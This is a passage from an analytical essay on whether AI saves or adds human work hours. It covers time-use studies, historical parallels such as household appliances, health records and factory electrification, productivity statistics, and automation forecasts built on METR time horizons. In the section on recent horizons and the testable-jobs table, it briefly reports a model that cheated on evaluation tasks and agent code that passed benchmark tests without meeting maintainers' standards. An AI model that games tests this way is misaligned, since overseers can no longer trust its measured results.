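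That would be a large effect, about a tenth of the average working week in the sample, and there are reasons to doubt its size. The diaries end in 2023, when many people in exposed jobs were not yet using chatbots, so the increase among actual users would have to be even larger. Exposure is measured by occupation, so the estimate could partly reflect other changes in office jobs that year, as companies revised their rules on remote work. Each person filled in only one day, which the researchers multiplied by seven. The sample leaves out the technology sector, where people adopted AI fastest.

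The differences between workers are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues found that the increase was largest where a few employers dominated local hiring and where companies faced strong competition for customers. After the shift to remote work in 2020, hours also rose more in jobs that were more exposed to AI tools for monitoring staff. So AI may lengthen the workday partly by making people easier to supervise, an effect separate from how fast they finish a task.

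Workers in South Korea report keeping some of the time that AI saves them. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the country's central bank in May and June 2025. Users estimated that AI had cut their working time by 3.8 per cent, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. People who saved more time did not produce more, and the share of the workday that users spent on breaks and other leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. About half of the users had saved no time at all. These are the workers' own estimates, which often overstate AI's benefits, and respondents to an online survey may have little reason to admit that they are working longer.

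The surveys also do not show how long the pattern will last. By August 2026, about a third of American workers who used AI at work said it had cut one or two hours from their tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). If those savings are real, employers have a reason to ask for something in return.

### When the extra hours are worth working

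Longer total hours are worthwhile if they produce something worth more than the time. Suppose customers buy 100 reports at a price equal to one hour of labour each, and AI halves both the hours and the price. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, they buy 283 reports, and the work takes 141 hours instead of 100. Customers buy the extra reports at the new price but not at the old one, so each is worth between half an hour's and a full hour's pay to them. Using Cunningham and Whitfill's method of adding up the gains under the demand curve, customers are better off by the equivalent of about 83 hours' pay, even after paying for the additional 41 hours.

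Whether workers also gain depends on whether they are paid for those hours. If an agency hires another writer, cheaper reports have created a job. But a salaried team that writes all 283 reports for the same pay has worked 41 hours unpaid, and the benefit goes to the customers or the employer. The American diary data fit this second case best, since the days lengthened most where workers had the least bargaining power.

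Higher standards are harder to judge. A report that took 10 hours before AI might now take 12 but compare three scenarios instead of one. The two extra hours are well spent if the client would have paid for them, but they may be wasted if the standard rose only because competitors' reports got longer. Two firms bidding for the same contract could each use AI to cut the time they spend on a bid from 20 hours to 10. If each then adds analysis and improves its graphics to outdo the other, both may return to 20 hours, and one will still lose the contract. Household appliances may have raised standards in a similar way, by making clean clothes an everyday expectation.

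Extra hours are most clearly a loss when the person who decides on them doesn't have to work them, as with the engineers who had to finish their colleagues' pull requests, or when people misjudge how long the work takes. For example, someone might expect to build an app in two hours and spend 20, when the app was worth only five hours of their time.

Tired people also make mistakes, which Ranganathan and Ye consider one of the main risks of the longer and denser days they observed. In Lijo's example, an escaped defect takes ten hours to undo. If an extra hour of work in the evening raises the chance of such a defect by 10 percentage points, it creates an average of one hour of work for somebody else, which cancels out the extra hour.

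## Earlier labour-saving tools and the productivity paradox

Long before AI, people bought tools that made their tasks faster and then worked as many hours as before. The best-studied case is housework. In *More Work For Mother*, a history of household technology, Cowan (1985) argues that modern American women spend as much time on housework as women did in the colonial period. The colonial figure is an inference because nobody kept time diaries then, but the twentieth-century figures rest on measurements. In *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, Cowan points out that people no longer had to haul wood, carry water or beat rugs, yet housewives in 1960, 1970 and even 1980 worked about as many hours as those between 1910 and 1930.

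### Fifty-five hours of housework

The individual chores did get faster. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) describes a US government study from the 1940s of a farm wife doing 38 pounds of laundry. By hand, the washing took her about four hours and the ironing four and a half. With electric appliances, the washing took 41 minutes and the ironing an hour and three-quarters, a saving of about 70 per cent. Washing and ironing three and a half times as much laundry would have used up the whole saving.

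In a 1974 *Scientific American* article, the sociologist Joann Vanek compared time surveys from the 1920s to the 1960s. She found that full-time homemakers did about 55 hours of domestic work a week throughout that period, according to *Joann Vanek*, an online reference page from You On AI Field Guide.

Part of the explanation is that standards rose. Daminger notes in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that appliances spread while the public grew more concerned about cleanliness. Wearing the same shirt for days became unacceptable, and vacuum cleaners picked up dirt that brooms had left behind, so a good housekeeper of the 1950s had to do more than her mother had.

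Households also lost their helpers. Cowan estimated that a housewife in 1950 could produce alone what a housewife in 1850 had needed a staff of three or four to produce. A family that could put its washing in a machine found it harder to justify paying a maid. Suppose a housewife worked 55 hours a week and her maid worked 60. If the maid leaves and the housewife still works 55 hours, the appliances have saved her no time, but the household's total labour has fallen by more than half.

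Other work moved back into the home. Many families had sent their washing to a commercial laundry, and shops had delivered groceries. Once families owned a washing machine and a car, the housewife did the laundry and the shopping herself. Cowan also argues that factory goods mainly replaced the work of men and children. Store-bought flour ended trips to the mill and new stoves ended wood chopping, but someone still had to cook, and meals became more elaborate.

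Researchers disagree about the data. Cowan herself notes that the early studies had small samples and defined work differently, so an hour at the playground with the children was work in one study and leisure in another. The economist Valerie Ramey explains in NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* that most early studies also covered only one segment of the population. She combined them and linked them to recent surveys to get figures for the whole population.

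Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, estimates that women's weekly housework fell by about six hours between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 between 1965 and 2005. Men's rose by 13 hours over the whole period, and the population average rose slightly. Her definition of housework includes cooking, cleaning, shopping, managing the household and caring for relatives, according to NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008).

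Ramey's and Vanek's estimates can both be right. Suppose housewives do 55 hours of housework a week and women with jobs do 25. If the share of women with jobs rises from 20 to 70 per cent, the average falls from 49 hours to 34, even though neither group's hours have changed. Women may have done less housework because they took jobs, and appliances may have helped them to take those jobs.

Greenwood and colleagues cite a much larger fall, from 58 hours a week per household in 1900 to 18 in 1975. Those figures cover only meals, laundry and cleaning, and leave out childcare and shopping, where appliances help least. The 1900 estimates are also the weakest in any of these series because they predate the time studies.

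Over the same century, output per hour in the paid economy rose eightfold. At home, a load of washing took far fewer hours, but people used much of the time saved to have cleaner clothes and better meals and to manage with fewer servants. Housework is therefore good evidence that total effort can stay high when people want more, but it only weakly supports the claim that a tool can make the same product take longer.

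### Doctors and electronic records

Electronic health records are a closer parallel to AI in the office because they changed how professionals write, read and check documents. Many American hospitals and practices adopted them after a 2009 federal law introduced payments for doing so.

Verma, Ivanov and colleagues (2020), in *Analyses of electronic health records utilization in a large community hospital*, used software that registered typing, clicking and mouse movements to measure how long 248 physicians actively used electronic health records. The physicians used them for 3.8 hours a day, or 37 per cent of their working time, whereas earlier surveys had put the figure at four to six hours. Interns, the least experienced, spent 45 per cent of their working time on the records.

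The load looks heavier for doctors who see patients by appointment. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* reports nearly six hours of active record use for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, with much of that use outside clinic hours. The data came from a single software vendor, whose definition of clinic hours may not match real schedules. Observers who followed 211 visits for *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* found that record work took 35 per cent of an in-person visit, or just over eight minutes of an average 24.

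Physicians often keep working after their last patient has left. In *Road to Better Work-Life Balance?*, 317 primary care physicians worked for nearly an hour and a half after their last visit, in a day that averaged nine hours. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* reports that emergency physicians spend more than a third of their shift at the computer and another one to two hours there after it ends.

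None of these measurements shows how much time the software added, because doctors also read and wrote notes on paper. Measuring that requires timing work with and without the software. Poissant and colleagues reviewed such studies of early systems in *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Time Efficiency of Physicians and Nurses* (2005). Nurses spent about a quarter less time on documentation when they used computers, while doctors who used them at the bedside spent 17.5 per cent more. Other measures of workload can miss such a change altogether. *National estimates of the impact of electronic health records*, for example, counted a doctor's minutes with each patient and visits per week, but left out the time spent reviewing records before seeing the patient.

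The extra hours did bring a benefit. Bates and colleagues (1998) studied a Boston hospital where doctors had begun entering prescriptions into a computer that checked them. Serious medication errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55 per cent, from 10.7 to 4.9 per thousand patient-days. If entering orders had taken doctors an extra five minutes per patient per day, they would have spent about 14 hours for each error prevented. A serious medication error can easily cause more work than that, as well as harming the patient.

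Electronic records also made new services possible, such as letting patients write to their doctors. Primary care physicians spend 50 per cent more time on their inboxes than the average doctor. Patients benefit from the answers, but doctors often write them in the evening. Companies now sell AI tools to reduce the work that earlier software created or moved onto doctors, including the note-taking software that UCLA physicians tried.

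### Solow's remark and four explanations

Computers presented a similar puzzle on a larger scale. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, had been growing slowly in the United States since the early 1970s, although companies were buying more and more computers. Economists call this the productivity paradox.

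Erik Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, sorted the possible explanations into four groups.

- **Mismeasurement.** Statisticians may miss what computers improve, such as convenience, variety and speed. If they measure a bank's output by the cheques it processes, cash machines make the bank look less productive, because customers write fewer cheques.
- **Lags.** The costs of a new system come at once, but people need years to learn to use it well.
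- **Redistribution.** A computer may help one firm take customers from another without raising the output of the two together.
- **Mismanagement.** Managers may buy systems that do not pay off, or use them to do things that are not worth doing.

All four explanations can apply to an AI tool, but they have different implications for total human effort. If the cause is mismeasurement, the benefit already exists and only the statistics are wrong. If it is a lag, the extra hours are temporary. If it is redistribution or mismanagement, society never recovers those hours.

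Firm-level data soon made mismanagement less plausible as a general explanation. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1996), in *Paradox Lost?*, studied 367 large firms from 1987 to 1991 and found that money invested in computers brought a much higher return than other capital. That return was gross, so part of it only covered the computers' rapid depreciation. Firms could also have raised their returns by winning customers from rivals, which increases a firm's measured productivity without adding to total output.

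### Electric motors in old factories

The argument that productivity gains lag behind new technology owes most to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machines in American factories. By the early 1920s they supplied a little over half. Manufacturing productivity did not rise quickly until then.

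In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. The position of the shafts determined where the machines stood, and the shafts had to turn even if only a few machines were in use. Factories first used electric motors mostly to turn the same shafts, which saved some power but did not change how the work was done.

The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and new routines, and owners of serviceable old factories had little reason to hurry.

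A letter from the San Francisco Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, compares the histories of electricity and AI. It dates the principles of electricity to the 1820s to 1840s, commercial lighting to 1879 and the transformed factory to the 1920s. The last date it gives for AI is ChatGPT's release in 2022, with question marks in place of a date for the transformation. Messer's (2026) opinion piece, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the gains will not show until today's companies stop cutting costs and start building.

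David's account seemed to hold for computers. American productivity grew by 3.3 per cent a year from 1996 to 2004, according to the San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026). Federal Reserve economists Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the speed-up in the late 1990s to making and using information technology. But from 2005 to 2022 growth was back to 1.5 per cent a year. One reading is that computers raised the level of productivity once, and growth slowed after firms had made the most obvious changes. Syverson notes in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) that most economies had a similar slowdown.

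### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson proposed a theory of the lag in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm adopts a technology with many uses, it has to redesign its work, train its staff and develop new products. These are investments, since they take labour now and help production later. But statisticians don't count most of them as output, as they would count a new machine. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, in a J shape.

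A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, each of whom makes one product a year. When it adopts AI, ten of them stop making products for two years to work out how to use it. What they learn raises output per production worker by 10 per cent in the second year and by 20 per cent from the third. The last column of the table values the ten employees' work at the number of products they could have made in that time.

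| Year | People reorganising | Products made | Products per employee | Output per employee, counting the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 120 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

In the first year, statisticians would understate the technology's effect on productivity, reporting a fall of 10 per cent although people were working as productively as before. In the third year they would overstate it, reporting a rise of 21 per cent when the true rise was about 9 per cent.

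A related error affects total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. In the third year the firm is using know-how that it paid for earlier but that is not counted as capital. Total factor productivity therefore appears to rise more than it does, because part of the gain is the return on that investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once such investment related to computers and software was counted.

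During the early dip of the J-curve, nobody can tell from productivity figures alone whether a firm is investing or wasting time. A firm whose employees spend a year on AI projects that lead nowhere also reports lower productivity.

### American productivity in late 2026

Productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which reports the official release of 5 November. That figure may still go up, because Brown (2026) reported three weeks later, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, that a new estimate had raised economic growth.

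Quarterly productivity growth rates vary widely. The second-quarter rate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) was only 1.4 per cent. Growth over a whole year is steadier, at 2.2 per cent to the second quarter and, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2.1 per cent to the third. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) put the trend at 2.5 per cent in the spring, the strongest since the revival that ended in 2005.

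Output per hour can grow faster without better technology. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) lists other causes, such as more equipment per worker, a more experienced workforce, and heavier use of existing workers and machines. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that investment and heavier use together have contributed 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2023, nearly double their earlier contribution. Productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, and these two causes seem to explain about 0.6 points of that increase.

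Fortune (2026) reports that total factor productivity, which strips out the effect of extra equipment, has hardly grown since a surge after the pandemic. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* concludes that workers have better tools but the economy has not yet become more efficient overall.

This does not rule out a role for AI, because data centres and chips are themselves investment. Oliner and Sichel counted the effect of firms buying more computers as part of computers' contribution, and doing the same for AI would give a higher figure than looking only at total factor productivity. The stronger objection is that the speed-up began in early 2023, when few firms used generative AI for much of their work.

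The clearest sign of an effect is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7 per cent since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8 per cent of workers, but the blog's figures imply that each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector makes up about 7 per cent of the economy. The extra six points of growth would therefore add roughly 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

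Even that gain may have little to do with workers finishing tasks sooner. A data centre needs few staff, so a company that rents out more computing power raises its output per worker whether or not AI helps any of its employees.

### Economists who do and do not see AI in the data

*千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes a survey by the US National Bureau of Economic Research of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent of the executives said that it had had no measurable effect on employment or productivity in the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and a quarter did not use it at all.

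Some executives who see no measurable effect may work at firms that have not tried to measure one. Still, the answers agree with *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), in which Federal Reserve Board economists find that most firms use AI little or not at all and that its effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects later.

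Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (interview by 冯 for Yicai, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Productivity grew by 2.1 per cent a year over that period, so AI would account for less than a twentieth of the growth.

Furman divides firms by where they stand on the J-curve. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, so their hours have risen and their productivity has fallen. Most have not adopted AI on any scale. Perhaps 10 per cent have learned to use it and gained a lot. He expects the other firms to follow, which would keep productivity growth at around 2.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

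Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that AI has raised productivity in some fields, but he sees no "AI miracle" in the national figures. By his calculation, the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which was falling in 2026. He spoke in July, before the strong third-quarter figures came out, but one good quarter would not refute him, because firms can temporarily raise output per hour by working their staff and machines harder.

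The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an effect as small as Furman's, less than a tenth of a point a year, would not be visible in data that change by two points from one quarter to the next. Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, reports a similar split between industries, with only technology firms benefiting so far.

### How far the comparison holds

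Slow productivity growth does not by itself mean that each product takes more labour. If the statistics are accurate, flat output per hour means that a product takes about as many hours as before. AI would be adding labour across the economy only if output per hour were lower than it would have been without AI. The national figures show no sign of this, but they could hardly show it even if it were happening.

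Suppose every employee used AI for an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, the average among the executives surveyed. If AI made that work 19 per cent slower, as in METR's first trial, each person would lose about 14 minutes a week, or 0.6 per cent of their time. Spread over three years, that would lower productivity growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. If AI made the work twice as fast, it would raise growth by about 1.2 points a year, which would be visible in the statistics. The statistics can therefore rule out large, widespread savings, but not a modest slowdown in the tasks where people use AI.

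Productivity statistics also leave out some hours of work. They exclude unpaid housework, so appliances could not have raised measured productivity by shortening it. If the official count of hours excludes doctors' evening work on health records, medicine looks more productive than it is. The same could happen when employees prompt an AI system from home.

The theory of lags does not explain housework either. Families' hours stayed long because they wanted cleaner clothes and no longer paid others to wash them, not because they needed 60 years to learn to use a washing machine. Waiting would not have shortened those hours. AI users' long hours will therefore end, as a J-curve implies, if they are spent on learning and reorganising, but may persist if they are spent on meeting higher standards.

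The well-known examples are also a biased sample. Economists write about electric motors and computers because these eventually raised productivity, while the technologies that firms tried and abandoned are less well known. The examples show that a large gain can follow a slow start, but not how likely that is.

Unlike earlier tools such as electric motors and washing machines, AI can do part of its own steering and checking. In the software company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers took on much of the checking as output grew, and the share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. If AI systems can also do some of the reorganising of work, the dip in the J-curve could be shorter than it was for electricity. Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist quoted in the Yicai article, says that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on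 the economy in their first five years, but that many people expect generative AI to be faster.

Other differences make adjusting to AI harder. AI needs a kind of checking that electric motors never did, because a report can be polished and still be wrong. AI models also change every few months, and some of what people learn about one is useless with the next. The firm in the example gave up 11 products over two years and then gained 20 a year, so it made up the loss in about seven months. If a new model had made its know-how useless after six months, the firm would not have made up the loss and would have had to start again.

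## What this means for forecasts of automation

National statistics show the effect of a technology only years later, so economists who forecast what AI will do to productivity usually start from individual tasks. They estimate how much time AI saves on each task, then add up the savings across the economy. Any human effort they leave out of the task estimates is also missing from the total.

### From one task to the whole economy

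Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that AI cuts task time by 80 per cent is the best-known recent example. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), they had Claude read 100,000 anonymized chats. It estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, about 90 minutes on average, and how long the user had spent on it with AI. They then matched the chats to an official American list of the tasks in each occupation and weighted each task by the wages that employers pay for it. The calculation is

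growth in output ≈ share of work affected × ln(time without AI / time with AI).

If AI affects 11 per cent of work and makes those tasks five times as fast, productivity rises by 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17.7 per cent. Spread over the ten years assumed for everyone to adopt AI, that adds 1.8 percentage points a year, equal to the annual rate of American productivity growth since 2019.

The logarithm reflects an assumption that people keep spending 11 per cent of their time on these tasks and produce five times as much of them. If they produced only as much as before, they would save 8.8 per cent of their hours (0.11 × 0.8), and output per hour would rise by less than 10 per cent. Producing the new, larger output by hand would have taken 44 per cent longer. On METR's three measures of uplift, the same speedup therefore gives 10 per cent for old tasks, 19 per cent for value and 44 per cent for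 new tasks. The 19 per cent is the logarithmic 17.7 converted into an ordinary percentage.

METR objects that people may give Claude only the memos that suit it, which could lower the figure a lot. If the fivefold speedup held for only a third of the time people spend on these kinds of task, the gain would be about 6 per cent. METR adds that, with enough of this switching, an arbitrarily large speedup in the chats could accompany an arbitrarily small rise in the value of people's work.

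### Labour that the chats do not show

Claude's estimate of the user's time covers typing, reading and thinking up questions, so it includes time spent steering Claude in the chat. Claude was also instructed to allow for relevant work outside the chat, but could not see that work. Nobody knows how long users spent checking drafts against their sources and fixing them, or how long their colleagues spent on rework. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimated time savings are therefore probably too large.

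The table applies the formula to a 90-minute task that takes 18 minutes with AI, and adds unseen work to every such task.

| Unseen human work per task | Total time with AI | Gain in output over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 min | 17.7% |
| 15 min | 33 min | 11.0% |
| 30 min | 48 min | 6.9% |
| 60 min | 78 min | 1.6% |
| 90 min | 108 min | −2.0% |

In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, review took about 27 per cent of the time the work would have taken by hand. For a 90-minute task that is 24 minutes, which would cut the gain to about 8 per cent even if the reviewer never found a mistake. The last row applies only if people keep using a tool that slows them down, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial.

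Tamkin and McCrory tested how well Claude estimates the time a job takes, using 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Its estimates correlated with the real times at 0.44, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. They had no such check on the time people took with AI.

Anthropic has since allowed for tasks that the model gets wrong, which lowers the estimate from 1.8 to about 1.0 points a year, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*. *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, also tries other assumptions about how easily one kind of work can replace another. METR points out that the report still applies a single speedup to each task category, so METR's main objection stands.

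### Why two forecasts differ sixteenfold

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a calculation very similar to Anthropic's and estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Anthropic's estimate on that measure is about 1.1 per cent a year, some sixteen times as much over the same period.

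A factor of 2.4 in the gap comes from the share of work affected. Acemoglu counted about 4.6 per cent of tasks, because he expected many others would not be profitable to automate within ten years. Another factor of six comes from the saving per task. Acemoglu used 27 per cent, the average from two experiments, while Anthropic used 80 per cent, which becomes 161 after taking the logarithm.

The two forecasts therefore differ mainly in how much human time a task still takes with AI. Acemoglu's figure measures this better because it comes from observed work rather than a model's estimates from chats. But the experiments used tools from 2023 or earlier, and today's are much better. Anthropic's forecast also holds AI at its 2025 level for ten years, so even the higher forecast could be too low.

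### Tasks a model can do and tasks people can hand over

Other forecasters extrapolate the difficulty of the tasks that AI can complete, usually measured by METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of an expert's work, at which a model has a given chance of success, usually 50 per cent. The model itself usually finishes much faster. The horizon has been doubling every few months. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warns that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task, so the trend alone does not show that they will soon hand over jobs of a week, and then of a month.

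One reason is reliability. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the horizon at a higher success rate *p* is, in the formula that METR (2026) uses,

*h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*),

where *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and an 80 per cent horizon of two. The formula then puts its 98 per cent horizon at six and a half minutes. METR says that some tasks need at least that success rate to be worth automating, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. The six and a half minutes are only an illustration, since METR's data can't support estimates at such high rates. It would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of length to measure a 99 per cent horizon.

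A 50 per cent success rate can be good enough where checking is quick, because people can discard the failures and try again. But trying again helps only if the failures are random. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Telling these groups apart in advance would save people a lot of time, because they would otherwise have to check everything.

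METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. They need little background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee also draws on years of conversations and unwritten rules. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

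Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and use a computer. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Longer time horizons may not proportionally reduce the help that agents need from people. METR expects that when an agent needs half as many interventions, each one will take longer because the agent will fail in more complicated ways. Five interventions of twelve minutes take as much of a person's time as ten interventions of six minutes.

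### The newest horizons

METR regards measurements of time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, and the best models have reached that range. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, depends almost entirely on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) puts the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if these count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of the three a good measure.

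Outside analysts trust the trend in METR's time horizons more than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

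Even a reliable past trend does not determine future growth. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different growth curves that matched the data equally well. Under one curve, horizons reach 125 years between 2031 and 2033, and under another, between 2028 and 2032. The reanalysis also found METR's 80 per cent horizons about ten times too long, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

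Forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026).

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress is still exponential on tasks where a program can check the result. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But the newest models are rated "borderline above the bar" on this work, while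 models a year ago were clearly below it.

The gap also appears inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the companies' figures with horizons he derives from models' general test scores. For the same models at 80 per cent success, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

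The 80 per cent level probably exaggerates the difference. If a fifth of employees' requests failed for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password, even the shortest tasks would not reach 80 per cent and the horizon would be zero. Even so, a forecaster who treats a benchmark horizon as the length of job that employees can hand over will predict automation far too early.

### When human effort falls all at once

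Extending the slowdowns into the future would be just as wrong. In Liang's model, effort drops suddenly once the system can do a whole job alone, and a trial that ends before the drop provides little evidence that it is coming. If a job takes ten hours by hand, successive models might bring the time with AI from twelve hours to eleven and then to ten. A forecaster would see a tool that saves no time, but the next model might cut the time to half an hour.

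This has already happened in work that a computer can check. Game publishers sell only machine code, so players who want to change an old game first have to rebuild its source code. They usually work on one function at a time, writing code that should produce the same instructions, then compiling it and comparing the result with the original. This used to take teams of volunteers years. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). The site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes AI's success to the automatic comparison. An agent can fail a thousand times without using human time, because nobody has to look at the failures.

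The same happened in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem about how well computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems, and supplied a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic says its model found the central algorithm with no human input.

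A person who relies on a machine-checked proof only has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, which takes the same time however long the proof is. Understanding the proof is separate work, and people still chose to do it. Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler versions within days.

The faster reliability improves, the more sudden the drop. Liang describes a person who checks a long job often enough to keep at least an 80 per cent chance that every step since the last check is right. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, the person has to check every 22 steps, or about 91 times in a job of 2,000 steps. At 99.9 per cent, nine checks are enough, and at 99.99 per cent, the person doesn't need to check before the end. Doubling the length of the job still doubles the number of checks, as Liang's model predicts, but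 each tenfold cut in the error rate reduces the number of checks by about nine-tenths.

The fall would probably look gradual across a whole economy even if it were sudden for each kind of work, because different kinds would reach the point at different times. The point also depends on the stakes, because Lijo's threshold for checking is lower where mistakes take longer to undo. A company may stop checking internal summaries years before it stops checking contracts.

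### Which jobs a machine can test

An automatic test removes the need for checking only if the customer would accept every product that passes it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows how a model can pass a test without doing the work. The rejected code changes on SWE-bench passed the tests because the tests covered only part of what maintainers want.

| Job | What a program can test | What people still have to judge |
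|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a game's source code | Whether it produces the original program | Whether the code is readable |
| Proving a theorem | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement is the right one |
| Making a program faster | Running time and unchanged results | Whether the tests cover normal use |
| Adding a feature to an old project | Whether the tests pass | Design, documentation, style |
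| Writing a report for a client | Whether figures match their sources | What is missing, and whether it answers the question |
| Making an advertisement | Length and format | Almost everything else |

The rebuilt games also have the advantage that the original completely describes what is wanted, so nobody has to steer. The same is true of the AI-written copies of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that appeared around the same time, and of the Figma trial, where participants worked from a picture of the finished design. Most paid work has no original to copy. People can make some of it testable by writing thorough tests first, but deciding what to test is itself steering, and for a small job it may take longer than the job.

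Some jobs include tasks that AI can't do. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector, who can write the report faster with AI but still has to travel to the house. By Amdahl's law, the travel time limits how much faster the whole job can get.

### What a forecaster should measure

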